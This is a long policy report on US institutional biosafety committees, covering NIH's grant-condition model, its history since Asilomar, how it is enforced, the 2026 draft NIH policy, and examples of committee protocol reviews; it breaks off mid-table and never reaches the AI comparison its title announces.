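# Institutional biosafety committees: how research funders delegate hazard review to grantees, and whether AI safety funders could do the same

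## What institutional biosafety committees are and where they came from

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a group that a research institution appoints to review and approve its own work with biological hazards. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, requires an IBC at any institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering. The requirement dates from 1976 and is part of a set of rules now called the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules (the NIH Guidelines). Institutions accept these rules as a condition of their grants rather than as law, and NIH leaves most of the reviewing to the institutions. The term "delegated local review" describes this kind of arrangement, in which a funder requires hazard review and a body at the funded institution carries it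 out.

The current rules (NIH, 2024) cover all research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, even if someone else funds the individual project. They also cover NIH-funded work abroad. Virtually every American research university therefore has to have a committee, as do many hospitals and biotechnology companies, according to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the science magazine Undark. Three companies alone were running more than 1,000 committees for paying clients at that time. That four-year-old figure is a minimum, but it indicates the scale of the system.

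A committee decides whether an experiment may go ahead and with what precautions. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of the agency's grant terms, the committee checks that the project, procedures, personnel and facilities are adequate. The questions can be narrow. At New York Medical College, Undark's reporter watched members debate whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells, needed the lowest level of laboratory containment or the next one up. At NYU Langone Health, the committee considered whether a laboratory had suitable safety protocols for a strain of the Covid-19 virus adapted to infect mice.

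A committee must have at least five members, who together have enough expertise to judge the risks of genetic engineering. At least two must be unaffiliated members, who have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community. Institutional review boards, which oversee research on human subjects, and animal care and use committees are local committees that work in a similar way.

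### Recombinant DNA, risk groups and biosafety levels

The NIH Guidelines cover recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining separate DNA molecules and which can replicate in a living cell. They also cover synthetic nucleic acids, which laboratories synthesise or amplify by chemical or other means. They do not cover work with unmodified natural pathogens, though many institutions ask their committees to review that too.

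The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and submits it for review, makes the first assessment of risk. The assessment starts with the agent's risk group, a ranking from 1 to 4 by the harm it can do to people, and ends with a biosafety level (BSL), a set of laboratory precautions also numbered 1 to 4. The risk groups in the table are NIH's, and the biosafety levels follow a summary by Resnik (2024) in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

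| | Risk group: what the agent does to healthy adults | Biosafety level: a typical agent and some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No association with disease | *E. coli*; standard practice, surfaces that staff can clean easily |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious, often with a treatment or vaccine | Influenza, HIV; eye-wash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease, possibly with a treatment or vaccine | Tuberculosis; safety cabinets, controlled air flow, sealed windows |
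| 4 | Serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine | Ebola; an isolated zone, air-supplied suits, decontamination on leaving |

Risk groups classify organisms and biosafety levels classify laboratories, although both scales use the same numbers. An investigator may propose a lower biosafety level for a strain that has irreversibly lost its virulence, and should consider a higher one for a strain more dangerous than its natural parent. Combining sequences from several sources can also produce an organism riskier than any of them. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". For experiments that need approval in advance, the committee must approve both the risk assessment and the containment level. NIH therefore delegates decisions that depend largely on judgement, and two competent committees could decide the same case differently.

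Institutions must also appoint a biological safety officer if they do recombinant work at BSL-3 or BSL-4, grow cultures of more than ten litres, or work with gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow). The officer is an employee who inspects laboratories, advises the committee, and sits on it.

All of this concerns biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure and release, as distinct from biosecurity, the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse. Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, gives as an example of a biosafety failure the SARS virus's two escapes from a Beijing laboratory during the 2003–2004 epidemic, which infected nine people and killed one. His example of a biosecurity failure is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and which investigators traced to a biodefence researcher. Congress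 responded to the letters with legislation, and since 2002 federal law has controlled the possession, use and transfer of a list of especially dangerous "select agents". Two federal agencies enforce it with background checks and laboratory specifications. Genetic engineering in general has no equivalent statute, for a reason that dates from the 1970s.

### Asilomar and the 1976 Guidelines

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg and Stanley Cohen at Stanford University, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, and their colleagues worked out how to join DNA from different organisms. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, one fear was that disease genes placed in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, could turn it into a carrier of cancer. Another was that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics could escape. In 1974,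 a panel of prominent scientists under Berg published a letter in *Science* warning that some of the new molecules "could prove biologically hazardous" and asking colleagues to hold off from certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Researchers widely observed the moratorium. That same year, according to Resnik's chronology, NIH formed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national expert panel to advise it on such experiments.

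The National Academy of Sciences then convened a meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, which Berg chaired. Some people had asked for laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to attend, but those who came were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and public officials. The attendees agreed to continue the moratorium on some experiments and asked NIH to write guidelines that would match precautions to types of experiment. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, and they required funded institutions to set up biosafety committees.

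The official summary of Asilomar did not contain the word "regulation", according to Undark, and in 1976 NIH likewise issued guidelines rather than regulations. If an institution breaks the NIH Guidelines, the agency can demand changes and, at least in theory, withdraw funding, but the Guidelines give it no power to prosecute or fine anyone. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, later concluded that the goal had been "self-governance".

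### The Kennedy bill

The choice met opposition at once. Two months after Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held his first hearings on the new genetics. Time's *DOOMSDAY* records the joke that went round among sceptics: for perhaps the first time in history, "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". In 1976 David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the same objection in institutional terms. NIH was "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research", he told a public hearing, and yet the public was supposed to trust it to write unbiased rules and enforce them. (Cambridge went on to give the NIH standards the force of city law.)

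By 1977 Kennedy had a bill before the Senate that would have moved oversight from NIH to a federal commission, which would license and inspect research facilities. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its licence, and its scientists could be fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation. These details come from *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account that the libertarian magazine Reason published while the bill was pending. It is useful mainly as a record of what the scientists were saying. One senior biologist compared the bill to Lysenkoism, the Soviet state's enforcement of a false theory of heredity, and others compared it to censorship before publication.

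The scientists' more substantial argument was based on evidence. By April 1977 several of the people who had first called for caution, including Berg and Cohen, had concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger. Roy Curtiss, another of the group, sent the NIH director a long letter arguing for looser rules. Five years of experiments had produced billions of altered bacteria and, according to Reason, had harmed nobody. In June, 137 delegates at the Gordon Conference, an annual meeting of molecular biologists, signed a letter to Congress against the bill. Guidelines could be revised as such evidence came in, whereas a statute would have fixed the alarm of 1975 in law. Major scientific organisations opposed the bill, and it failed.

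The later record supports the scientists' argument about flexibility. NIH lists 28 amendments to the Guidelines between July 1994 and September 2024, and Congress could hardly have amended a statute that often. The Guidelines also justify local discretion on the grounds that their drafters could not foresee every experiment and that "motivation and good judgment are the key essentials" of protection. But the evidence that the biologists brought to Congress, including five years without an injury, was about the size of the hazard, so it did not answer Clem's complaint about who should judge it. The five years are also weak evidence of what would have happened without restrictions, because researchers were observing first a moratorium and then strict containment rules.

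Edward Hammond, an activist who began requesting committees' records in 2004, sharpens this long-standing objection in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (2020), a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network. He argues that when NIH penalises a grantee, it also casts doubt on its own decision to fund that grantee, and so has a reason to hold back. NIH replies that funding and oversight belong together. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of its Office of Science Policy, told Undark that the agency's mission was to fund research responsibly, and that "the 'responsible' portion is where the oversight function comes in". NIH also maintains that its close involvement in reviewing biomedical research equips it to manage the committees. Neither side disputes that the funder knows the work, but they disagree about whether that knowledge outweighs the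 conflict of interest.

### How responsibility moved to the local committees

The 1976 system had two layers: a committee at each institution and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at NIH. Over the following decades both came to review less, and the NIH committee eventually disappeared.

The first change was that NIH gradually relaxed the rules after 1976, as laboratory experience accumulated and the feared dangers failed to appear, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts. The NIH director can exempt classes of experiment that pose no significant risk to health or the environment, after giving notice and taking public comments. The exemptions now cover much of the work with baker's yeast and with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the species at the centre of the fears of 1974. Investigators do not have to register exempt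 work with the committee. For another class of low-risk experiments, they may begin on the day they submit the paperwork, and the committee reviews it afterwards.

The national panel kept a role for much longer. MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet March 2013* (2013) lists six categories of experiment, two of which the panel still reviewed in 2013. One was a small class of experiments that also needed the NIH director's approval, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it. The other was human gene transfer, the introduction of engineered genetic material into people. By then, gene therapy took up much of the panel's agenda, which made its role vulnerable when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates clinical trials of new medicines, increased its own oversight of gene therapy.

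NIH argued that the two bodies were duplicating each other's work, and it cut back the panel's powers in 2016. In 2018 it proposed that the local committees keep reviewing gene-transfer trials for biosafety but drop tasks that the FDA or the institutional review boards already performed, such as checking consent forms. The final change, in April 2019, removed the national panel from the Guidelines. A successor met for the first time that December. Its role was to advise the NIH director on new technologies in general, and it had no authority to review particular experiments.

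Hammond thinks this ended any real oversight from above the local committees. A committee that was unsure about an experiment could once ask the national panel to review it in public, and a member who had been outvoted could hope for a second hearing there. The father of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager who had died in a gene therapy experiment, was among those who asked NIH to keep the panel's oversight of gene therapy. Hammond writes as a campaigner, and he slightly overstates when he calls the local committees the last line of defence. The NIH director must still approve the drug-resistance experiments, and NIH staff must approve the cloning of genes for the most potent toxins. For nearly everything else, his description is accurate. The duplication argument also justifies only part of the change NIH made. It has force for clinical trials, which the FDA reviews, but very little for laboratory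 experiments that never involve a patient.

### The 2026 draft policy

NIH now proposes to replace the NIH Guidelines. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced a revision in September 2025, arguing in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (Bhattacharya, 2025) that oversight should extend to risks beyond genetic engineering and that some common low-risk techniques now needed less of it. NIH considered more than two hundred comments while drafting, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, and on 19 August 2026 it released the Draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards (the 2026 draft policy). According to a table comparing the old text with the new (NIH, 2026), the draft keeps the local committees and the grant condition but extends the committees' scope to biohazards in general, including unmodified disease agents. The draft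 is open for public comment until 19 October 2026, and as of 7 October NIH had not issued a final version. Under the timetable in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would take effect six months after final publication. If NIH waits for the comment period to end, the policy would take effect in the second half of April 2027 at the earliest, and the existing Guidelines apply until then.

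## How the grant condition works and how NIH enforces it

The terms of an NIH award bind the institution that accepts it. NIH holds the institution responsible for appointing the committee, training the members and making sure that its scientists comply. Every year the institution sends a list of the members, with short biographies, to NIH's Office of Science Policy, which administers the Guidelines. The office decides whether the membership meets the requirements, but NIH leaves nearly all decisions about experiments to the committee.

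The principal investigator answers for full compliance "on behalf of the institution". An investigator whose project needs prior approval may not start or change it until the committee agrees. Investigators must also train their staff, show them the protocols that describe the hazards, correct unsafe work and report accidents. If an investigator breaks the rules, the institution decides what to do, usually through the committee, and sends NIH a full report. NIH can put pressure only on the institution, which holds the award, and not directly on the investigator.

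The employer also pays most of the cost. According to Gillum and Vogel (2022), researchers cannot charge biosafety staff to a project under federal grants, so institutions have to find the money elsewhere, and the jobs often have low pay and high turnover. Scientists may also learn of their duties late. In a member survey by ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety staff, one respondent asked NIH to bring up the requirements during grant review rather than "when the agreements are about to be executed".

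### One grant, many projects

NIH (2002) reminded grantees that the condition covers "even privately funded projects" at an institution with NIH support for recombinant work. If an NIH-funded project breaks the Guidelines, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for that project and for other recombinant research at the same institution. If a privately funded project breaks them, NIH has no grant to withdraw from that project, but it can penalize the institution's NIH-funded recombinant research instead. A violation in a foundation-funded laboratory can therefore put other laboratories' NIH grants at risk, which gives the administration a reason to enforce the Guidelines in all of them.

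A 2020 report from the Mayo Clinic shows that the condition extends to research NIH has not funded. A biosafety officer there notified NIH of an incident in a laboratory whose work the clinic had paid for itself. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, obtained the form and published it with other NIH records. The officer dated the incident to 10 February and the laboratory's report to the biosafety office to 26 March, 45 days later. The Guidelines give investigators 30 days to report a significant accident, so the laboratory apparently missed the deadline. The biosafety office learned of the incident only when the laboratory reported it.

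However, the Guidelines apply only to institutions where NIH supports research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, so a college whose only NIH grant pays for a survey of patients is not covered. NIH's 2026 draft policy would remove that limit by covering biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives "any NIH funding". The draft also covers unmodified disease agents, so one NIH grant of any kind could bring all of a university's laboratory work on human pathogens under the policy.

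The Guidelines also cover a clinical trial if an institution used NIH money to develop the engineered product being tested and then sponsors or takes part in the trial, even if NIH does not fund the trial itself. An institution that only supplies the product to someone else does not count as taking part.

### Laboratories outside the condition

NIH can only encourage a laboratory that has no NIH support to follow the Guidelines, but some of these laboratories have obligations to other bodies. The National Science Foundation's *Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a section of its grant manual from the early 2000s, requires the foundation's grantees in the United States to follow the NIH Guidelines. This requirement covers only research that the foundation funds, whereas NIH's condition extends to the rest of the institution.

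Boston and Cambridge require anyone who does recombinant DNA research to maintain a committee, with or without NIH money. Boston also requires approval from an independent city committee for any research in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local rules "don't necessarily provide any additional safety". But Leon Bethune of the Boston Public Health Commission said the city's inspections gave people an assurance "that federal oversight alone cannot provide". Few other cities have adopted similar rules.

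Biotechnology companies that take no NIH money may register a committee voluntarily, and NIH makes some allowances for their trade secrets. The best estimate of how many do so dates from 1987, when the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH and received 261 replies. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) estimated that only about half of recombinant DNA companies had a registered committee. Registered companies followed the rules more consistently than public institutions did. The Guidelines require emergency plans, which 73 per cent of the company committees had adopted, compared with 41 per cent of the public ones.

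The comparison is encouraging about companies that register voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about the rest, because companies with strong safety programmes had the least to lose by registering. GAO also relied on committee chairs' reports about their own committees. It compared the committees' procedures with the Guidelines because too few violations had been reported to judge the committees by their violations.

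Registrations have since multiplied, but they can't be used to update GAO's estimate. One practitioner quoted in *Gene Therapy Studies on the Rise Due to Market Demands*, an article from 2017 or later, counted 1,300 registered committees. Much of the growth comes from clinical trials. Under the rules in NIH's *Externally Administered Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBCs)* (2011), every trial site must register separately, even if one outside body runs the committee for all of them, so a trial at 50 clinics can produce 50 registrations. NIH's public register, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, lists obstetrics practices with commercial committees on the same page as Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It also omits every company that has chosen not to register.

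ABSA International wants a single framework for biological risk "regardless of funding source". A grant condition cannot provide one, because a funder has no power over a laboratory that does not want its money. In its request for comments on the draft policy, NIH asks for ways to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. The draft would also stop covering some research that the Guidelines now cover, including work on genetically modified plants and on plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, according to a comparison of the two texts by NIH (2026).

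### Foreign recipients and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

The condition is narrower outside the United States, where it covers only the research that NIH supports and some trials of products developed with NIH money. If the host country has its own rules for recombinant research, the project must follow them. If it has none, an NIH-approved committee or an equivalent body must review the project, and a national authority must accept the project in writing. In both cases, the safety practices must be "reasonably consistent" with the Guidelines.

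The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese centre for coronavirus research, shows how little NIH may be able to find out about a committee abroad. The institute received NIH money indirectly, through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York. EcoHealth proposed to build chimeric coronaviruses, which combine parts of different viruses, and to test them in Wuhan. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has been highly critical of the project, describes the plan as having "no direct American oversight".

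The grant proposals mentioned a biosafety committee at the Wuhan institute. When Undark asked whether the institute had ever registered one, an NIH spokesperson did not answer and pointed to the list of current registrations, which did not include the institute. There is some evidence that a committee existed. A biography on an NIH website in 2014 described Zhiming Yuan, a scientist at the institute, as the committee's long-standing chair. Yuan did not respond to Undark's questions, and the magazine could not obtain details of the committee's meetings. The public record does not show whether the committee reviewed the NIH-funded experiments. It is also unclear which part of the rule on foreign research applied, since China had no unified biosafety policy until October 2020.

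The missing committee records raise doubt about whether NIH could verify that a foreign recipient had met the terms of its award. They do not settle whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which scientists still disagree about. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over laboratory records that NIH wanted. The penalty was severe, but it came years after the experiments and ended any influence NIH had through its funding.

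The 2026 draft has no separate clause on research abroad. If NIH applied the draft literally, a foreign institution with any NIH grant would have to follow the policy in its other biohazard research too. NIH would then be responsible for far more work in places where it has had trouble checking the research it funds.

### What NIH learns from institutions

NIH depends on institutions to tell it when something goes wrong. Under the current rules, institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Anyone else may submit a complaint, which should go to both NIH and the institution.

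The Intercept (2022) obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents, including 18 years of incident reports that described hundreds of accidents. That is a low number for a system of this size. Laboratories may have been careful, or they may have left incidents unreported, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. One respondent to ABSA International's survey wanted NIH to find out whether some institutions under-report.

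The 2026 draft would change both the institution's standing commitment and its reports to NIH.

| | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing commitment | Registration of the committee, with an annual update on its members | Written assurance of compliance, subject to NIH approval, for up to four years |
| Most serious incidents | Immediate notice of known exposures at BSL-2, and of known or possible exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Notice within 24 hours, then a full report within 30 days |
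| Violations of the rules | Report within 30 days | Notice within 24 hours, then a full report within 30 days |
| Lower-risk incidents | Report to NIH if significant | Report to the committee only |
| NIH's own disclosure | Release of reports under the Freedom of Information Act | Annual public summary of incidents |
| Near misses | No separate channel | Voluntary, confidential reports to a national centre |

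The assurance would be stronger than registration. An official with authority to commit the institution would have to submit it, naming the people responsible for biosafety and linking to the institution's procedures. No covered research could go ahead until NIH had approved the assurance, and NIH could later restrict or withdraw its approval. This would let it act against a whole programme without cancelling individual grants. Still, NIH would be approving documents, and the draft's list of NIH responsibilities does not include inspections. The current Guidelines provide for NIH staff to inspect BSL-4 facilities periodically and other laboratories "as deemed necessary".

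Institutions must already notify NIH immediately of the more dangerous exposures, so the 24-hour deadline is a fairly small change. The new rule would cover more kinds of event, including equipment failures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 that could have released an agent, even if the backup systems worked. At the lower levels it would drop many reports that ABSA International considers burdensome and of little value to NIH. Institutions would, however, have to post both kinds of report online. The draft is unclear about when the 24 hours begin, since it requires notice "within 24 hours or as soon as the institution becomes aware of the incident". A faster deadline for institutions would do little in a case such as Mayo's, where most of the delay came before the biosafety office knew of the incident.

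The proposed National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center would collect reports of near misses and procedural failures that institutions have no duty to send, remove identifying details and look for patterns. It would be a federally funded research centre, separate from the NIH office that handles compliance. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, as long as the event did not cause an infection or a release into the environment. The reasoning is that people will describe their mistakes more freely if they cannot lose a grant for it.

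That promise may cover less than institutions would like. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, they would have to report failures to NIH even when the backup worked, although these are near misses in the ordinary sense. They would also have to report any violation, such as work without committee approval, at every biosafety level. Suppose a laboratory sends the centre an account of a near miss that reveals nobody had approved the experiment. The institution would still have to report the violation to NIH, and the draft protects only data submitted voluntarily. A cautious university lawyer might advise against sending anything until NIH explains how the promise fits with the duty to report.

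### The sanctions and their use

Under the current Guidelines, NIH has two formal sanctions: it can cut funding, or it can require its advance approval for some or all of an institution's recombinant projects. The second removes the local committee's power to authorise work alone, and could delay every laboratory on a campus. In the draft, NIH adds a third sanction, special conditions on an award, and warns that enforcement may affect the institution's future funding. Under both texts, the federal health department's general rules govern how NIH cuts off money.

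NIH began to look at committees more closely in 2004, the year Edward Hammond started to request their minutes. *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees* (Patterson, 2004), a memorandum to every institution with NIH funding, listed the sanctions and announced site visits for the following year. Amy Patterson, who directed the NIH office then in charge of the Guidelines, gave the growth of biodefence research as one reason for the reminder. By 2005 her office was investigating complaints from Hammond's organisation, which had assessed 218 college and university committees by how they answered his requests. According to *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (GMWatch, 2005), a press report copied by a campaign group, NIH staff believed many universities had misunderstood rules that were open to several interpretations.

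NIH designed its visits to teach, which was sensible if misunderstanding was the main problem. In its guide to the programme, NIH said the visits aimed to raise awareness of the requirements and learn what difficulties institutions faced. The visits also included an evaluation. Emory University's *Upcoming National Institutes of Health (NIH) Site Visit* (2014) told staff to expect a team on 18 March 2014 that would review the university's compliance and concentrate on its committee. That same month, NIH revised its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014), a checklist institutions could use to examine their own committees.

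Eight years later, NIH described a more limited role. "We don't conduct audits, because that isn't really our role as a funder," Jessica Tucker of the Office of Science Policy told Undark in 2022. She said that NIH worked with institutions on problems "as they arise", and acknowledged that it did not check proactively whether committees were functioning. This is hard to reconcile with the visit to Emory, unless the programme had lapsed or NIH did not regard such visits as audits. NIH does make that distinction for its general compliance visits to grantees, which it says are "not viewed as investigations or audits". It does not appear to publish a running count of its biosafety visits or the sanctions it has imposed, so outsiders have to judge its enforcement from individual cases.

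One of those cases is Virginia Tech, where Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH concluded that the committee was not working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman, who later chaired the committee, told Undark that scientists had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt. He came to believe that a committee could be effective if it had a committed chair and strong support from the university. This is one participant's account, and he has some reason to think well of the reformed committee, but it is a clear example of NIH finding a failed committee and getting it to do its work, apparently without withdrawing any money.

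NIH threatened the University of Wisconsin more openly. In 2013 a laboratory there had two accidents, a spill and a needle prick, with modified strains of H5N1 avian influenza. The university planned to quarantine exposed researchers at home. According to The Intercept, NIH threatened to end the laboratory's grant unless the university changed that plan. NIH alleged in a letter that university officials' concerns included the stress that hospital quarantine would cause the worker. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and long-standing critic of American biosafety policy, told The Intercept that this was "not a persuasive argument", because most major hospitals have isolation rooms.

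### Whether the threat is credible

Ebright describes the whole system as "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced". It is not voluntary for institutions with NIH grants, which have accepted a binding condition, but his other two complaints are harder to dismiss. A related objection is that withdrawing money is too blunt a penalty for NIH to use. Stopping all recombinant research at a large university because of one careless laboratory would punish many scientists who had done nothing wrong and damage the research that NIH exists to support. University administrators know this, so they may discount the threat.

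NIH has penalties small enough to use, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. At Wisconsin, it threatened one laboratory's grant over one plan. At Virginia Tech, it imposed a lot of extra work on a committee that had failed, without closing the laboratories. The Guidelines also let NIH limit funding instead of ending it, or take over approvals for only some projects.

NIH is much less able to detect violations than to penalize them. An institution weighing the risk of breaking the rules will consider how likely NIH is to find out as well as how severe the penalty would be. Without audits, detection depends mainly on the institution's own reports and on complaints from outsiders. A university whose committee approves everything without reading it, and whose laboratories have not yet had a serious accident, may therefore face little risk of a penalty, however well graduated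 the sanctions are.

NIH argues that cooperation corrects more problems than punishment would, and has described its relationship with the institutions it funds as "predicated on trust". Fear of losing a grant could make people hide accidents, and a committee that has misread the rules needs an explanation more than a penalty. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, adds that institutions have their own reasons to avoid a weak programme, because there are "too many places where that can lead to trouble". In her experience weak programmes are rare. These are reasonable arguments for being lenient with an institution that reports a problem, but weaker arguments against looking for problems, since NIH cannot help a committee whose failings it does not know about. The Virginia Tech case also fits them poorly, because NIH required the committee to repeat its reviews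 rather than just advising it to.

The federal select agent programme has fewer of these difficulties. Because it rests on law, it applies to anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin, whether or not the government funds the work. The two agencies that run it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, can act even when there is no grant to withdraw. But the programme covers only the agents on its list, while the grant condition covers a wide range of genetic engineering, including work with unlisted organisms. A university that engineers a select agent with NIH support has to comply with both systems, while a private company that engineers an unlisted organism without federal money may be subject to neither unless it is in a city such as Boston or Cambridge.

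The politics of grants has also changed since Tucker spoke in 2022. In the draft law article *Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield notes that federal funders have long used grants to impose rules on biosafety, human subjects and animal welfare. He contrasts this with the Trump administration's unilateral use of science funding to influence what universities study, whom they hire and how they invest. Universities may now find the threat of losing federal money more credible, but they may also be more likely to suspect that a biosafety penalty has another motive. That suspicion would make it harder for NIH to maintain the trust it relies on.

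Some biosafety professionals would prefer NIH to use its funding as leverage earlier, when it chooses whom to support. One respondent to ABSA International's survey proposed that NIH consider safety inspections and an institution's past response to lapses when it makes awards, so that institutions with poor standards would have to improve "to remain competitive". That comment received nine likes from other participants. Another, with four likes, proposed that peer reviewers assess biosafety as part of each application, in place of separate oversight by NIH. Either change would let NIH respond to small failings by putting an institution at a small disadvantage when it applies for grants, without having to cancel research already under way. But the proposal to use safety records depends heavily on the inspections. Without them, NIH would have to judge institutions largely by the incidents they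 had reported themselves, and a university that reported every accident could lose out to one that reported none.

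## How a project is reviewed and which decisions go up to the funder

After assessing an experiment's risk and proposing a biosafety level, the principal investigator registers the project with the committee. For most work that needs advance approval, the registration must specify the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host organism, the vector (the virus or other carrier that takes the DNA into the host), any foreign protein the investigator intends to produce, and the containment conditions.

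Besides the agent's risk group, NIH expects investigators to consider how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, how much the laboratory will handle, whether a vaccine or treatment exists and what the inserted gene does. The procedure can matter as much as the organism. A laboratory may grow dengue virus in culture at BSL-2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for experiments that infect animals with it. The committee assesses the same points itself, along with the facilities and staff training, before it votes.

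### One protocol from submission to vote

On 15 January 2026, the committee at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, an NIH research campus in Montana, considered a request from the virologist Heinz Feldmann to add a strain of SARS-CoV-2 to an existing registration. Researchers at the University of North Carolina had adapted the strain to infect mice, which would let Feldmann's laboratory test vaccines in ordinary mice instead of mice engineered to carry the human receptor for the virus. The strain also causes a disease closer to the human one. The committee belongs to NIH rather than to a grantee, but its minutes (NIH, 2026) show the steps a university committee would also take.

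Members checked whether the entries on the form were right for the agent. In some places the laboratory had entered ABSL-4, the strictest level for animal work, and the committee corrected this to ABSL-3. It specified a disposable gown, double gloves, shoe covers and a respirator, and listed the safety courses that staff had to take. Members saw no danger of misuse but decided that the work met the criteria for a separate review of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or products could also be misused to cause harm. They then approved the amendment by nine votes to none, on condition that the laboratory made four corrections to the form, none of which changed the experiment, and that the dual-use reviewers looked at the project.

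The meeting covered three amendments in 36 minutes, and the committee's three local unaffiliated members were all absent. The coronavirus amendment had no assigned reviewers because it involved no recombinant DNA. The other two amendments, both approved at BSL-2, had two reviewers each. At least on paper, the project that needed the strictest containment had the least preparation, because the scope of the NIH Guidelines depends more on the technique a laboratory uses than on the danger of the organism.

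The committee also had some latitude over the containment level. NIH had told committees to start their assessments by treating SARS-CoV-2 as a risk group 3 agent. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* describes how an interagency working group later reviewed newer information on the virus, population immunity and medical countermeasures. In December 2024, federal agencies moved the virus to risk group 2 and lowered the minimum containment from BSL-3 to BSL-2, according to Emory University's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Working with SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The Montana committee still chose BSL-3, and its minutes don't include a reason.

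Other committees have set different requirements. UCLA allows animal experiments with SARS-CoV-2 at ABSL-2, with specific respiratory protection, while Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) requires ABSL-3. Both are compatible with the federal classification, which sets a minimum and lets local committees decide whether to require more.

Decisions at the lower levels can be just as fine-grained. The San Diego Biomedical Research Institute's *IBC Minutes* (2026) describe a project that would use a purchased viral vector to deliver the human gene for alpha-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, to rodents. The project was assigned ABSL-1 with BSL-2 practices, which put it on the border between the two levels. The committee approved it unanimously and asked the laboratory to handle the vector solution at BSL-2, presumably because a spill or needle prick with the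 concentrated solution is a more direct hazard than later contact with the animal.

Committees often attach changes to an approval. In Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026), members approved one registration as it stood and four with edits. Many edits were clerical, but some were about safety. For a SARS-CoV-2 project, the committee recommended a newer generation of lentiviral vectors, carriers derived from the family of viruses that includes HIV. It told another investigator to discuss the hazards of the vectors "in terms of probability and consequences". A committee can also withhold approval until the investigator makes the changes. One committee's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that decision for a study of antibiotics in mice infected with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.

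Review continues after the first approval. The Montana case was an amendment, and committees also reconsider projects at renewal. In January 2026, the committee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed the renewal of a project to make antigens from *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis. According to CDC (2026), members noticed that the form listed two laboratory strains of *E. coli*, only one of which was exempt from the Guidelines, and they approved the renewal with changes. Under the 2026 draft policy, an approval would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to submit a new registration. During that period, the committee or its delegate would have to approve any change that could affect the safety assessment, and the committee would have to check periodically that laboratories were meeting its conditions.

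### Who approves which experiments

The current Guidelines sort experiments into six classes, named after the sections that describe them. An experiment's class determines whether the project goes to NIH.

| Section | Typical work | Who must approve it | When work may begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug needed to control it in people, animals or crops | NIH director and committee | After both approvals and at least 15 days of public comment |
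| III-B | Cloning genes for toxins with a median lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram | NIH Office of Science Policy and committee | After both approvals |
| III-C | Human gene transfer | Committee at the trial site, and all other relevant authorities | After all approvals |
| III-D | Engineering agents in risk groups 2 to 4; many animal experiments; gene drives; cultures over ten litres | Committee | After approval |
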